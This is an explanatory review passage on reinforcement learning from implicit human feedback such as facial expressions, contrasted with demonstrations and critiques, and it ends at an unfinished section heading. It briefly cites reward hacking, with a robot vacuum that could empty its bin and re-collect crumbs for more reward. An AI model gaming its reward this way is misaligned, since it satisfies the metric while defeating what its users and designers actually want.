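# Learning reward signals from facial reactions and other implicit human feedback, compared with demonstrations, critiques and guidance

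## How agents learn from people, and what counts as implicit feedback

Learning from implicit human feedback is a branch of machine learning that uses people's unprompted behaviour, such as a smile, a frown or a muttered complaint, as evidence of what they want a machine to do. In older methods, a person deliberately teaches the machine by demonstrating the task, marking its mistakes, pressing a "good" or "bad" button, or giving directions.

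Suppose a robot vacuum catches the fringe of a rug in its brush and stalls, and a person sitting nearby frowns. The person didn't mean the frown as a message to the vacuum, but Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* that reactions like this still contain information about how well the person thinks the machine is doing. At best, a vacuum with a camera could learn from the frown that something in the last few seconds was bad. The frown doesn't show what was bad (the rug, the noise, the route), how bad it was, or what the vacuum should have done instead. It may also have been a reaction to something unrelated, such as an electricity bill the person was reading.

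### States, actions and rewards

Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. Its vocabulary helps explain what the frown could change in the machine. An *agent* is a program or robot that chooses actions in an environment, here the vacuum. A *state* is everything about the situation that bears on the choice, including where the vacuum is, which patches are dirty, and how much battery remains. An *action* is a move the agent can make, such as driving forward or turning left. The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. A *reward function* assigns a number to what happens, as a measure of how good it is.

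The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected *return*, which is the sum of present and future rewards, with later ones counting for less. The return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward t steps from now and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose a designer gives the vacuum +10 for reaching a heap of crumbs, −4 for tangling the rug's fringe and 0 for everything else, with γ = 0.9. Driving straight across the rug tangles the fringe now and reaches the crumbs one step later, for a return of −4 + 0.9 × 10 = 5. Driving round the rug takes three steps with no reward and reaches the crumbs on the fourth, for a return of 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29, so the best policy is the detour. If the designer lowers the penalty for tangling the fringe to −1, crossing the rug returns −1 + 9 = 8, and the best policy is to tangle the fringe. Few rug owners have had reason to calculate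 that the best policy changes at a penalty of 1.71.

Reward functions are generally difficult to design by hand. Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, describe hand-made ones as costly, dependent on expert tuning and usually good for only one task. An agent may also earn a high reward in a way its designers did not expect, which Li (2024), in *A Design Trajectory Map of Human-AI Collaborative Reinforcement Learning Systems*, lists as reward hacking. For example, a robot vacuum rewarded for each crumb it collects could earn more by emptying its dustbin and collecting the same crumbs again. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, write that in many real problems, defining a valid reward function is as hard as solving the problem, and that there may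 be no true reward function when the judgment is a matter of taste.

Cui and colleagues build the difficulty into their definition of the learning problem. They keep the states, the actions and the discount factor, but the reward function is now the person's own, and the agent cannot see it. Instead, the agent receives a stream of observations of the person. The probability of each observation depends on what the agent has done and on the person's hidden reward function. Suppose that owners who care about their rugs frown at a tangle 60% of the time, and owners who do not care frown 10% of the time. Starting from even odds, one frown raises the probability that this owner cares to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1), or about 86%. A blank face lowers it to about 31%. The agent is not given the 60% and 10% figures, and much of the research on reactions is about where it can get them.

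### Four ways to teach on purpose

In a *demonstration*, the agent learns from a person who performs the task or moves the robot through it. For example, the owner pushes the vacuum around the rug by hand, and the agent records the vacuum's direction at each point.

In a *critique*, a person reviews what the agent has already done and marks which parts were good or bad. For example, the owner opens a map of this morning's route and marks the detour round the rug as good and the ten minutes under the sofa as bad.

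*Evaluative feedback* is a score that a person gives a behaviour as it happens. For example, the owner watches the vacuum and presses "bad" as it moves onto the rug's fringe.

With *guidance*, a person tells or shows the agent what to do next or where to focus. The owner says "do the hall first" or points at the spilt rice.

Researchers do not use these terms consistently. In *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021) use "human guidance" to cover evaluative feedback, preferences between two behaviours and several other kinds of input. The narrower sense above is closer to an experiment Li describes, in which people's guidance reduced the set of actions an agent had to consider in a game called Sophie's Kitchen.

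The methods also require different abilities. Zhang and colleagues observe that a person may lack the skill to write a reward function or demonstrate a task. They compare such a person to a sports coach, who gives useful feedback despite being unable to perform at the athlete's level.

### Feedback without the intention to teach

In all four methods, the person intends the agent to learn. Metz and colleagues classify feedback partly by this intent. People may want to evaluate the agent, instruct it, or describe something useful to it, such as a rule that wooden surfaces need a special cleaner. They may also have no such aim and simply grimace while a household robot cleans something badly. The grimace is *implicit feedback*, which is information about what a person wants that comes from behaviour they did not mean as instruction. A *reaction* is implicit feedback in the form of a facial expression,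 head movement, gesture or vocal sound. Cui and colleagues use "implicit" similarly, for signals that people naturally give off in social interactions without aiming to communicate explicitly.

Other researchers use "implicit feedback" to mean quite different things, so readers can easily misapply a finding about one kind to another.

One of these is silence. A trainer with a "good" button may stop pressing it because the agent has made a mistake or because it no longer needs praise. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) argue that tapering praise is useful because it saves the trainer effort once the agent has adopted the good action. Metz and colleagues note that a system can interpret non-engagement as silent agreement. But interpreting silence in these cases means interpreting deliberate teaching, and doesn't involve the trainer's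 facial reactions.

Clicks can also count as implicit feedback. *Evaluation of Interactive Machine Learning Systems* (2018) traces the split between explicit and implicit feedback to information retrieval, the study of search systems. Someone who clicks on the third search result wants to read that page, and may not know that the search engine treats the click as a judgment of relevance. The person isn't trying to teach the system, but the click is not a reaction in the sense above. Conversations with a language model can provide similar feedback. In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024), the model classifies what the user wrote after each answer in a past exchange. A correction counts against the answer, and moving on counts in its favour.

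Kim and colleagues use "implicit feedback" to mean brain signals. They record people wearing electrode caps and look for error-related potentials, which the brain produces involuntarily when a person notices a mistake. Kate Candon, a doctoral student at Yale who studies how people and robots work together, treats a person's own actions in a shared task as feedback. In Robohub's *Interview with Kate Candon* (2025), the task is making pizza. If the robot hands over an object and the person moves it aside, the person has in effect told the robot that it was the wrong object to hand over at that moment.

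Jeon and colleagues (2020) use "implicit" most broadly. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, they treat many kinds of human behaviour as choices that give evidence about reward, including the choice of how to give feedback. An owner who switches the vacuum off has also chosen not to steer it, which suggests that stopping it was the better response. This can count as implicit feedback even if the owner does it on purpose, because "implicit" here describes what the agent can infer from the choice, whatever the owner intended.

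### Where the line blurs

Feedback can also be classified by form rather than intent. Li defines explicit feedback as clear numerical input, and implicit feedback as anything people give through natural interaction, such as posture or gaze. Under this definition, a person who commands a wheelchair with hand gestures is giving implicit feedback, even though the commands are deliberate. Metz and colleagues treat form and intent separately. They count all unintended feedback as implicit, but implicit feedback can also be conscious. This scheme seems tidier, although the label "implicit" alone doesn't indicate whether the person intended to give feedback.

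A definition based on intent also has a problem, because a camera cannot record intent. When someone says "good job, robot" sarcastically, the words are praise but the tone is the opposite, and the speaker may be addressing the robot, a friend in the room or nobody. Candon told Robohub that language does not fit neatly into either category, and gave this as part of the reason for mostly leaving it out so far.

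People can also smile at a robot deliberately. Once the owner of the vacuum knows that it adapts to faces, they can smile to steer it, and Cui and colleagues list this kind of deliberate manipulation among the risks of their method. Some earlier experiments told participants to teach with their facial expressions. Deliberate smiles look like reactions but work as evaluative feedback, given with the face instead of a button. Those experiments show that a program can interpret deliberate expressions. Whether it can interpret spontaneous ones is a harder question, and the more interesting one here.

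### Facial action units

A program needs a description of a facial expression before it can learn from it. That description usually comes from the Facial Action Coding System, which the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. The system breaks expressions down into *facial action units*, each a standard code for one visible muscle movement. Unit 2 is raising the outer brow, unit 4 is lowering the brow, and unit 12 is pulling up the corners of the lips. The codes don't specify what a movement means. A polite smile is unit 12 alone, while a spontaneous one typically adds unit 6, raising the cheeks, and a coder can record either without deciding whether the person is happy.

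Human coders learn the system from a manual of more than five hundred pages. Software processes each video frame by finding the face, locating landmarks such as the corners of the eyes, cropping and straightening the image, and then estimating each unit. *OpenAHBU* (Wu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes detecting a unit, which yields a yes or no, from estimating its strength on a scale from 0 to 5. Cui and colleagues' system, EMPATHIC, uses a free toolkit called OpenFace 2.0, which does both. The toolkit's successor, OpenFace 3.0 (Hu, Mathur and colleagues, 2025), detects units but does not estimate their strength. It is faster, taking 38 milliseconds per frame on an ordinary processor (about 26 frames a second) where the older version takes 75 (about 13 frames a second).

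The software makes many mistakes. Researchers usually report its accuracy as an F1 score, which balances the share of reported movements that were real against the share of real movements that the software found. A perfect score is 100. Hu and colleagues report that their toolkit, OpenFace 3.0, scores 60 on DISFA and 62 on BP4D, two standard collections of laboratory video, compared with 50 and 53 for OpenFace 2.0. Wu and colleagues tested both toolkits on six collections and found much more varied results. OpenFace 3.0 scored 73 on DISFA but only 28 on BP4D, less than half of what Hu and colleagues report, and OpenFace 2.0's scores ranged from 19 to 70. Wu and colleagues' own toolkit scored highest on five of the six collections, but it had the advantage of being trained on other portions of them. Even so, it scored only 53 on Aff-Wild2, a collection of video from outside the laboratory,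 and 32 on CASME2, a collection of very brief expressions. Poor performance on brief expressions matters because many natural reactions involve small movements that last less than half a second. A system that relies on action units therefore has to interpret facial movements that may have been detected incorrectly.

### Kendall's tau

Researchers also need to score how well a program has learned a person's preferences. Suppose a program watches the owner's face for an afternoon and then guesses how the owner ranks three events: the vacuum picks up crumbs, bumps a chair, or tangles the fringe. *Kendall's tau* measures how closely the guessed ranking agrees with the true one. It subtracts the number of pairs in the wrong order from the number in the right order, then divides by the total number of pairs. If the true order, from best to worst, is crumbs, chair, fringe, the six possible guesses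 score as follows.

| Guessed order | Pairs right | Pairs wrong | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| crumbs, chair, fringe | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| crumbs, fringe, chair | 2 | 1 | 0.33 |
| chair, crumbs, fringe | 2 | 1 | 0.33 |
| chair, fringe, crumbs | 1 | 2 | −0.33 |
| fringe, crumbs, chair | 1 | 2 | −0.33 |
| fringe, chair, crumbs | 0 | 3 | −1 |

Random guesses average 0. But with three items, a random guess is perfect one time in six and scores above zero half the time, so a good score for one person is almost no evidence. Only an average over many people is very informative. The same applies to the main EMPATHIC test, which also ranks three kinds of event.

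### Three positions

Some researchers would have agents learn from the reactions people already give, which are plentiful and seem to require no extra effort. Others would rely on deliberate teaching, which provides more information per minute and is easier to interpret. Still others would combine the two. The disagreement comes down to five questions: how much reactions reveal about what a person wants, whether an agent can tell what a reaction is about, whether more data or other signals can make up for a weak signal, what burden giving the signal places on people, and what happens once an agent is trained to elicit favorable reactions.

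## The case for learning from reactions people already give

People scowl at robot vacuums, raise their eyebrows at cruise control and scold automatic doors. Cui and colleagues start from these examples and argue for learning from such reactions mostly because it takes no extra time or attention from people, unlike demonstrations, critiques and button presses. An owner scowls whether or not the vacuum has a camera, so a vacuum that could interpret the scowl would learn something from a reaction the owner was already giving.

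The argument for learning from reactions gets stronger the longer a machine is in use. The owner of a new robot vacuum might spend an evening teaching it and never do so again. That teaching goes out of date when the owner buys a second rug or has a baby who naps at three in the afternoon. But the owner still winces when the vacuum starts up during the nap. People react like this even when no learning is going on, so their reactions keep providing information after the training has ended.

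Reactions also come from people who would never agree to teach a robot. Cui and colleagues mention a robot that has to get through busy hospital walkways without disrupting anyone. Visitors won't stop to rate its route, but some will grimace when it blocks the lift. Other people are willing to teach but busy. *Towards Creating Better Interactive Agents* (Candon, 2023) describes someone who is making dinner with a robot and likes a clean workstation, and so prefers to fetch ingredients only when they are needed. Few cooks would write that preference down as a reward function or interrupt their cooking to press a feedback button.

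Reactions are useful for learning only if they are related to how well the agent is doing. Cui and colleagues think they are, because people tend to react when they care about the outcome, though this reasoning doesn't cover a bystander who doesn't care. Their system also did better than chance at ranking events from people's faces.

Reactions could also supplement a reward that arrives too rarely. A *sparse* reward might come only when the whole task succeeds, while a *dense* one comes throughout the task. Kim and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to move objects around obstacles, using a sparse reward, a hand-designed dense reward, or a reward decoded from brain signals. The brain signals worked much better than the sparse reward and about as well as the dense one, but recording them requires an electrode cap, which few people wear at home.

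### What Cui and colleagues concede

Cui and colleagues expect reactions to carry less information than deliberate teaching in the same amount of time, and think reactions may be harder to interpret correctly. They therefore call their method complementary to deliberate teaching, and see it as most useful where deliberate feedback is scarce or unavailable. In the abstract they promise better performance "at no cost to the human", but in their discussion of benefits they make the more defensible claim that the method takes "little to no" extra time and effort.

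A weak signal can provide more information in total than a strong one if it lasts long enough. Suppose, using invented figures, that one minute of critique reveals as much as thirty minutes of watching the owner's face. Ten minutes of critique would then be equivalent to five hours of reactions. If the owner spends half an hour a week in the same room as the vacuum, reactions would provide as much information after ten weeks. This assumes that the owner gives up on critiques after the first ten minutes and that later reactions add something new.

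### Whether deliberate feedback dries up

In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues put a software agent into LambdaMOO, a text-based online community, and let members reward and punish it. Over five months, 254 people did so 3,171 times, an average of about twelve times each. *Verbally Soliciting Human Feedback in Continuous Human-Robot Collaboration* (Candon, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) cites the Cobot project for the claim that people tend to stop giving feedback once they are satisfied. It also cites Guangliang Li and colleagues, who found that people give less feedback as a session goes on. Candon and colleagues expect people to give even less when they have a task of their own.

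When people start giving less feedback, designers can try to get them to give more. In *How humans teach agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues had students train a Tetris-playing program by pressing keys for good and bad moves. One version of the program responded to a drop in feedback by choosing moves it rated as worse. Its trainers gave more feedback overall, but the effect on how well the program learned was unclear.

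Candon and colleagues asked 71 participants for feedback on a robot teammate while they played Space Invaders with it. Each participant played six games, lasting about a minute and a half each, with Nao, a small humanoid robot that sat on the table and controlled a second spaceship. While steering and shooting, participants could press the up arrow for "good job" or the down arrow for "bad job". The experimenter told them that the robot already knew how to play but not how to be a good teammate to them, and that their feedback would improve its behaviour in future, though not during the session.

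For the first two games, the robot's ship stayed on its own side of the screen. In games three and four, it crossed over three times to help the participant, and the robot gave one spoken reminder per game. In the last two games, the ship helped only after clearing its own side. Candon and colleagues varied the reminder's timing and wording. About half the participants heard it just before the ship's first crossing, and the others heard it after the ship had gone back. The robot told half the participants, "Remember to give feedback so I am a better player!" and changed the ending to "so we are a better team!" for the rest.

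Participants gave an average of 8 pieces of feedback a minute across the six games, with a median of 4 and individual rates from 0 to 160. The reminder had a clear but brief effect. The best comparison is the ten seconds after the early reminder, when the other group had not yet heard one and the robot's ship was behaving the same way for everybody. In those ten seconds, the reminded group pressed between three and four times per person (22 a minute), and the other group about once (7 a minute).

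| Measure | Reminder before the new behaviour | Reminder after it |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback per minute, in the ten seconds after the reminder | 22.0 | 12.0 |
| Seconds from the reminder to the next feedback | 3.2 | 6.4 |

Candon and colleagues suspect that the early reminder worked better because it drew attention to something new that was about to happen. But timing had no significant effect on feedback over whole games or during the ship's later visits. The response also weakened with repetition. In the ten seconds after the reminder, the feedback rate fell from 20 a minute in game three to 14 in game four.

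The sizes of these effects call for some caution because the two timing groups already differed in the first two games, before anyone heard a reminder. Candon and colleagues adjusted for this difference using four characteristics they chose after noticing it, including agreeableness and how much feedback each person gave in the tutorial.

The wording made no measurable difference to how much feedback people gave. However, on a seven-point scale, those who heard "we" rated the robot less annoying (1.8 against 2.4) and agreed more strongly that their feedback was helpful (5.7 against 4.9). That might matter over months, if people keep giving feedback they believe is worthwhile.

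The study is fairly weak evidence that deliberate feedback declines over time. The rate varied between games, but no two games differed significantly, and all six together took less than ten minutes. The study is better evidence that busy people give little feedback from the start. These participants had come to a laboratory for $10 and agreed to train the robot, yet half of them gave feedback about four times a minute or less. Some of that feedback was also poor, as 30% of participants said they had given feedback "randomly" at times.

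In *Robot Learning During Collaborations with Non-Expert Robot Users*, the dissertation that includes the reminder study, Candon (2026) treats reactions as another source of information, which people "leak" while they work. But people may also stop reacting over time. An owner who has watched the vacuum stall fifty times may no longer frown. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that changing expectations could affect reactions, and they filmed each person for only three episodes of their main task, too few to tell whether people keep reacting after they would have stopped pressing buttons.

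### The formal problem

Even if people keep reacting, the agent needs a way to use their facial reactions to make a decision about the rug. Cui and colleagues call this problem *learning from implicit human feedback*. They build on the *Markov decision process*, the standard model in reinforcement learning, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. They expand that model's six parts, ⟨S, A, T, R, d₀, γ⟩, to eight, ⟨S, A, T, Rᴴ, Xᴴ, Ξ, d₀, γ⟩, where H is the human.

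| Symbol | Meaning | For the vacuum |
|---|---|---|
| S | The possible states | Its position, the dirt, the battery, and also the owner's mood |
| A | The possible actions | Drive forward, turn left, turn right |
| T | The probability that an action in one state leads to another | How likely the fringe is to tangle if the vacuum drives over it |
| Rᴴ | The person's reward function, hidden from the agent | How much this owner minds a tangle |
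| Xᴴ | The observations of the person that the agent can receive | Video frames of the owner's face |
| Ξ | The probability of each observation, given the states and actions so far and Rᴴ | How often an owner who minds tangles frowns at one |
| d₀ | The probability of starting in each state | It usually starts at its dock |
| γ | The discount factor | 0.9 |

The agent's goal is to maximise the return under Rᴴ. A smile has no value in itself, and matters only as evidence about Rᴴ.

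The 60% and 10% chances of a frown in the earlier example are two values of Ξ. Suppose the penalty for a tangle is 4 if the owner cares about the rug and 0 if not. As before, the vacuum should take the detour when the penalty is above 1.71. At even odds the expected penalty is 2, so it takes the detour. If it then tangles the fringe by accident and the owner's face stays blank, the probability that the owner cares drops to 31%, and the expected penalty drops to 1.23. If we ignore anything the vacuum might learn from another tangle, its best choice next time is to drive straight across. A frown would have raised the expected penalty to 3.43 and kept the vacuum on the detour.

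Real reactions don't arrive in step with the agent's actions, since a camera may record dozens of frames while the vacuum makes one turn. Two frowns may also come from the same bad mood, in which case the second adds little information. Cui and colleagues therefore let S include anything about the person or the surroundings that affects the observations, and let Ξ depend on the whole history of states and actions. Their own system makes the simpler assumption that reactions depend only on what the agent has just done or seems about to do.

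Rᴴ is also more flexible than an ordinary reward function because the person may keep track of what has happened and mind the third tangle more than the first. But Cui and colleagues assume that Rᴴ itself stays the same over time. This is a serious omission for a machine meant to keep learning for years. The organisers of *Interactive Learning with Implicit Human Feedback*, a 2023 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, listed preferences that change over time among their open questions.

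Cui and colleagues compare their problem to a partially observable Markov decision process, in which an agent must infer the state from uncertain observations. A robot vacuum with a faulty sensor may be unable to detect whether it is in the hall or the kitchen. It keeps a probability for each room, updates both as it bumps into things, and uses them to choose its actions. An agent learning from implicit human feedback does the same with possible reward functions, using people's reactions as its observations.

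The reward function is hidden from the vacuum. Even with a perfect map of the house, the vacuum can't determine whether to cross the rug, because that depends on how much the owner minds, which it can't learn by exploring the house. If the vacuum were given Rᴴ, the owner's reward function, only an ordinary reinforcement learning problem would remain. Treating Rᴴ as a part of the state that never changes would make this a standard partially observable problem, but keeping it separate makes it clearer what the agent has to learn.

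### Learning the mapping where the reward is known

The vacuum could do these calculations only because the example supplied Ξ. A real agent can't get Ξ from reactions alone. Mineiro (2023), in *Contextual Bandits without Rewards*, considers a simpler problem in which the agent makes one decision at a time and must infer a hidden reward from what it observes afterwards. An information-theoretic argument indicates that this requires additional assumptions. To see why, suppose the vacuum detects that its owner makes one face when crumbs disappear and another at tangles. These faces fit an owner who hates tangles and frowns at them just as well as one who loves tangles and lowers the brow in delight.

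Cui and colleagues avoid this problem by starting with a task whose reward function, R, they already know. They film people watching the agent and give them a reason to want it to succeed, so that Rᴴ should match R. In their experiment, participants' pay depended on the agent's score. Because R is known, a computer can label each moment of the recording with a number that describes how the agent was doing. This could be the reward itself, whether the action was the best one available (its *optimality*), or how much better the action was than the agent's average choice in that state (its *advantage*). A neural network then learns a *reaction mapping*, which predicts the label from the person's reactions.

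The mapping is then applied to a task where the reward is rare or missing. A person watches the agent, and the mapping turns their reactions into estimates of the missing values. The agent can use these estimates to adjust its policy directly, to decide what to try next, or to infer which reward function the person probably has. It can keep using the inferred reward function after the person leaves.

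The accuracy of the mapping depends heavily on whether the financial incentive makes participants care about the outcome. A participant who finds crashes funny may grin while losing money, and the network will learn to associate that grin with a bad outcome. It may then wrongly link other people's pleased grins to bad outcomes too.

The claim that this feedback takes no extra effort applies only to the person who watches the agent in the later task. Someone still has to recruit, pay and film the people who supply the training data. If one mapping worked for everybody, this would only have to be done once. Cui and colleagues expect a general mapping to be useful, but they expect training on a particular user or task to work better, and suggest that it could protect groups whom the original data represent poorly. But if owners have to sit through a filmed training session before the vacuum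 can interpret their faces, they are spending time on teaching again.

### Leaving the task out of the mapping

The mapping takes only the recording of the person as input. Cui and colleagues leave out the state of the task and the agent's action so that the mapping can be useful in other tasks. A mapping that has learned how people look when a simulated taxi displeases them might also recognise displeasure in someone watching a vacuum cleaner. If it relied on the positions of passengers and parked cars, it would lack the inputs it needed in a living room.

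Leaving the task out of the network's input also prevents a shortcut. In the training task, the agent's actions and their results determine the reward, so a network whose input showed the taxi hitting a parked car could predict the penalty without using the person's face. It could do very well in training without learning anything about reactions.

By contrast, the program that Knox and colleagues had students train learns to predict how much feedback a trainer would give for placing a Tetris piece in a particular spot, using 46 features of how the placement changes the board. It then chooses the placement with the highest predicted feedback. It can tie feedback this closely to the game because the meaning of each key the trainer presses is set in advance. But what it learns about placing Tetris pieces doesn't help with a different task, such as controlling a robot vacuum.

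Because the mapping leaves out the task, it can't use context to interpret a reaction. Cui and colleagues note that a smile can mean satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration, and often the easiest way to tell is to look at what the person is smiling at. If the owner gives the same grin when the vacuum finishes the hall and when it falls down the stairs, the mapping gives both the same score. The agent has information about the fall, but uses it only after the grin is scored, to decide which event the score belongs to.

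## The case for demonstrations, critiques and guidance

People who teach a machine on purpose can make it much clearer what their feedback is about. An owner who wants a robot vacuum to stay off the rug can press "bad" when it reaches the fringe, and not press it when they are upset about something unrelated, such as an electricity bill.

The owner's choice of what to teach is also evidence of what they want. They could push the vacuum anywhere in the living room, so if they push it along a path a hand's width from the fringe, they are probably showing it how to behave near the fringe. Good teachers choose examples that rule out likely misunderstandings, which people don't do when they wince.

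Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested one part of this argument in virtual reality. Participants gave feedback on how a robot kept its distance from them, some whenever they chose and others when the system prompted them. Compared with prompted feedback, unprompted feedback more closely matched how safe participants later said they had felt. This is good evidence for letting people choose when to give feedback, but weaker evidence for the value of giving it intentionally, because a wince also comes at a moment the machine didn't choose.

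Counting the options a person could have chosen gives a rough comparison of the methods. Metz and colleagues build on Jeon and colleagues' idea that every piece of feedback is a choice from a set of options. Suppose the vacuum takes eight steps and can move in four directions at each. A demonstration picks one of 4⁸ = 65,536 sequences, which provides at most 16 bits of information, though an owner who always pushes the vacuum along the wall provides far less. A critique that marks every step as good or bad picks one of 2⁸ = 256 patterns, or at most 8 bits. A single "good" or "bad" for the whole route provides at most 1 bit, as does choosing the better of two routes.

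The order fits the account in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (Basu, Singhal and Dragan, 2018). Demonstrations can tell a robot a lot but are hard for people to give, while comparisons between two routes are much easier to give but far less informative. The paper proposes also asking about features of the routes, which would let the owner mention the rug.

### Demonstrations

A robot can learn from demonstrations through *behaviour cloning*, in which it learns to predict the person's action from the state. If the owner turns left at the corner of the rug, the vacuum learns to turn left there too. But the demonstrations cover only the places the owner went. If the vacuum drifts off that path and faces a chair leg, it has no example to copy, so it may choose badly and drift further. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, note that these errors can grow with the square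 of the task's length, while feedback during the robot's own attempts can keep the growth linear. Doubling the task's length could therefore quadruple the error without such feedback, but only double it with feedback.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* uses the demonstration to infer a reward function instead. A vacuum that infers that its owner minds tangles can also avoid the tassels on a new curtain, if it recognises them as similar to the fringe. But many reward functions fit the same behaviour. *Active Reward Learning from Critiques* (Cui and Niekum, 2018) gives the extreme case of a reward function that is zero everywhere. It makes every route equally good, so any route is optimal, including the owner's detour.

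A common way to deal with this is to assume that people are *noisily rational*, which means that they usually choose better actions but sometimes don't. The probability that a person with reward function R chooses action a in state s is then

P(a | s, R) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over every action a′ available in s. Q(s, a) is the return under R from taking action a and then acting as well as possible. The number β describes how reliably the person chooses better actions. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the person almost always chooses the best action. Cui and Niekum write α for this number and treat it as the robot's confidence in the person's choices.

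In the rug example, the detour returns 7.29 for every owner. Crossing returns 5 for an owner who cares about the rug and 9 for one who doesn't. With β = 1, an owner who cares will demonstrate the detour with probability exp(7.29) / (exp(7.29) + exp(5)), or 91%. For an owner who doesn't care, the probability is 15%. Starting from even odds, one demonstration of the detour raises the probability that the owner cares to 0.91 / (0.91 + 0.15), or about 86%. The frown in the earlier example happened to have the same effect. With a different β, the same demonstration can be almost uninformative or nearly conclusive.

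| β | Chance of a detour if the owner cares | Chance of a detour if not | Probability that the owner cares, after one detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 56% | 46% | 55% |
| 1 | 91% | 15% | 86% |
| 2 | 99% | 3% | 97% |

The formula also provides evidence against the reward function that is zero everywhere. Under that function, an owner is equally likely to cross the rug or go around it, so the probability of ten detours in a row is 1 in 1,024. For an owner who cares about the rug, the probability is about 38%.

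The designer usually has to guess β. If the guess is too high, the vacuum will treat a slip of the hand as a firm preference. Demonstrations alone can't fully determine β, because doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged. They can't distinguish an owner who strongly dislikes tangles but steers carelessly from one who mildly dislikes them and steers carefully.

### The skill and time that demonstrations take

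Some people can't demonstrate what they want. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, give the examples of a robot with too many moving parts for a simple controller and a simulated helicopter that only an expert can fly. Others can do the task but teach it badly. Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025), in *Training People to Reward Robots*, study how to train novices to give demonstrations closer to an expert's, which adds a training step before they teach the robot.

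*Leveraging Human-In-The-Loop Demonstrations in Reinforcement Learning for Digital Twin-Driven Robot Flexibility* (2026) describes how hard it can be to collect usable demonstrations. One operator with occasional experience of virtual reality tried to guide a simulated robot to its goal within five seconds without touching a wall or an obstacle. In 35 minutes, the operator made 230 attempts, and only 10 were good enough to use. Much of this effort may have been unnecessary. A second set of demonstrations stopped short of the goal and took less time to collect. With either set, the retrained robot succeeded in 83–100% of test runs on average. Where the shorter demonstrations stopped, reinforcement learning could find the rest of the way by trial and error.

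Practised operators are much faster. *Res-HIL* (2026) reports that 100 demonstrations take about 30 minutes for inserting a peg into a hole and 60 minutes for handling a cable, or 18 to 36 seconds each. *Real2Sem2Real* (2026) reports about 48 seconds per demonstration, including resetting the scene. But in *Zetta-RSR* (2026), two operators spent four eight-hour days on 600 demonstrations, or 64 person-hours, which is more than six minutes per demonstration.

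Much of the gap comes from differences in what researchers count. The 64 hours include preparation, resets and breaks, while the recordings last only 24 hours. *Mulligan* (2026) reports a similar ratio for a cable-routing task, where a session took about three times as long as the recorded movement. An owner who plans to spend ten minutes demonstrating might therefore expect to spend half an hour, including time to reset the task between demonstrations.

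Computers can now greatly reduce this time. In *Real2Sem2Real*, a person spends about a minute filming one demonstration and scanning the scene, and a computer generates 2,000 simulated demonstrations from it in about two and a half hours. This is very useful for teaching a robot to place an object, but much less useful for learning what a particular owner wants, because 2,000 variations on one detour still contain only one choice by the owner.

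### Critiques

Marking a robot vacuum's mistakes on a map takes less skill than steering it around the furniture. The person doesn't need to know how the robot moves, or even be in the same building. Cui and Niekum suggest that a robot having trouble could contact a remote call centre, where somebody would critique its plan.

Their method, ARC, also chooses which behaviour to show the person. The robot keeps a large sample of reward functions that fit the feedback so far. It builds the sample by starting with a random reward function, changing it slightly many times, and usually keeping the changes that improve the fit. For each of several reward functions in the sample, it works out the best policy and adds the route, or *trajectory*, that this policy would take to the list of candidates. Cui and Niekum decided against building a route from the most informative single actions, because such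 a route might go back and forth between two spots and a person would struggle to judge it.

The robot then estimates how much it would learn from a critique of each candidate route. For each action on the route, it predicts how likely the person is to mark it good or bad, and how much each answer would change its beliefs about the reward function. It measures the change by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, Σ P log(P/P₀), where P₀ and P are the probabilities of a reward function before and after the answer. A surprising answer changes the beliefs a lot but is unlikely, so the robot weights each change by the answer's probability. It adds up the weighted changes, counting later actions slightly less, and shows the person the route with the highest total.

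For the vacuum, with β = 1 and even odds, a route across the rug has an expected gain of about 0.47 bits, while a route across bare floor that every owner would mark as good has an expected gain of zero. The vacuum should therefore propose crossing the rug, even though the proposal may alarm the owner.

To give a critique, the person divides the route into segments and marks each one as good or bad. For each action in a good segment, the robot computes the probability that a noisily rational agent would choose it, exp(βQ) / Σ exp(βQ). For each action in a bad segment, it uses one minus that probability. It multiplies these probabilities across all the marked actions to measure how well a reward function fits the critique.

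Telling a robot that an action is bad usually gives it less information than telling it that an action is good. If exactly one of four equally likely directions is right, learning that a direction is right provides 2 bits, while learning that a direction is wrong provides about 0.4 bits and leaves three possibilities. For this reason, Cui and Niekum expected ARC to learn less per round than a rival method that asks for demonstrations in the states where the robot is least sure what to do.

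The comparison used 100 random grids of 64 cells, where the reward depended on up to 48 features of each cell. Asking for demonstrations worked better over the first few rounds. After 12 rounds ARC had nearly caught up, and on the grids with fewer features it had overtaken demonstrations. ARC also used labelling more efficiently, since a route of eight steps needed only about two dividing marks on average to give the robot eight labelled actions.

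Cui and Niekum's comparison of effort generously counts one dividing mark as the same amount of work as demonstrating one action, although a person has to watch all eight steps before deciding where the marks go. They also tested ARC without people, using a program that already knew the best policy to do the marking. ARC learned less when they made some of the program's labels wrong, though lowering β helped when 40% were wrong. The results show that critiques can contain enough information to recover a reward function efficiently, but not that people find critiques easy to give.

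Also, in ARC, "good" means that no other action would have been better, but real owners may use the word differently. An owner might mark an adequate route as good because the vacuum finally avoided the stairs, and the vacuum would then learn that the route was ideal.

### Evaluative feedback

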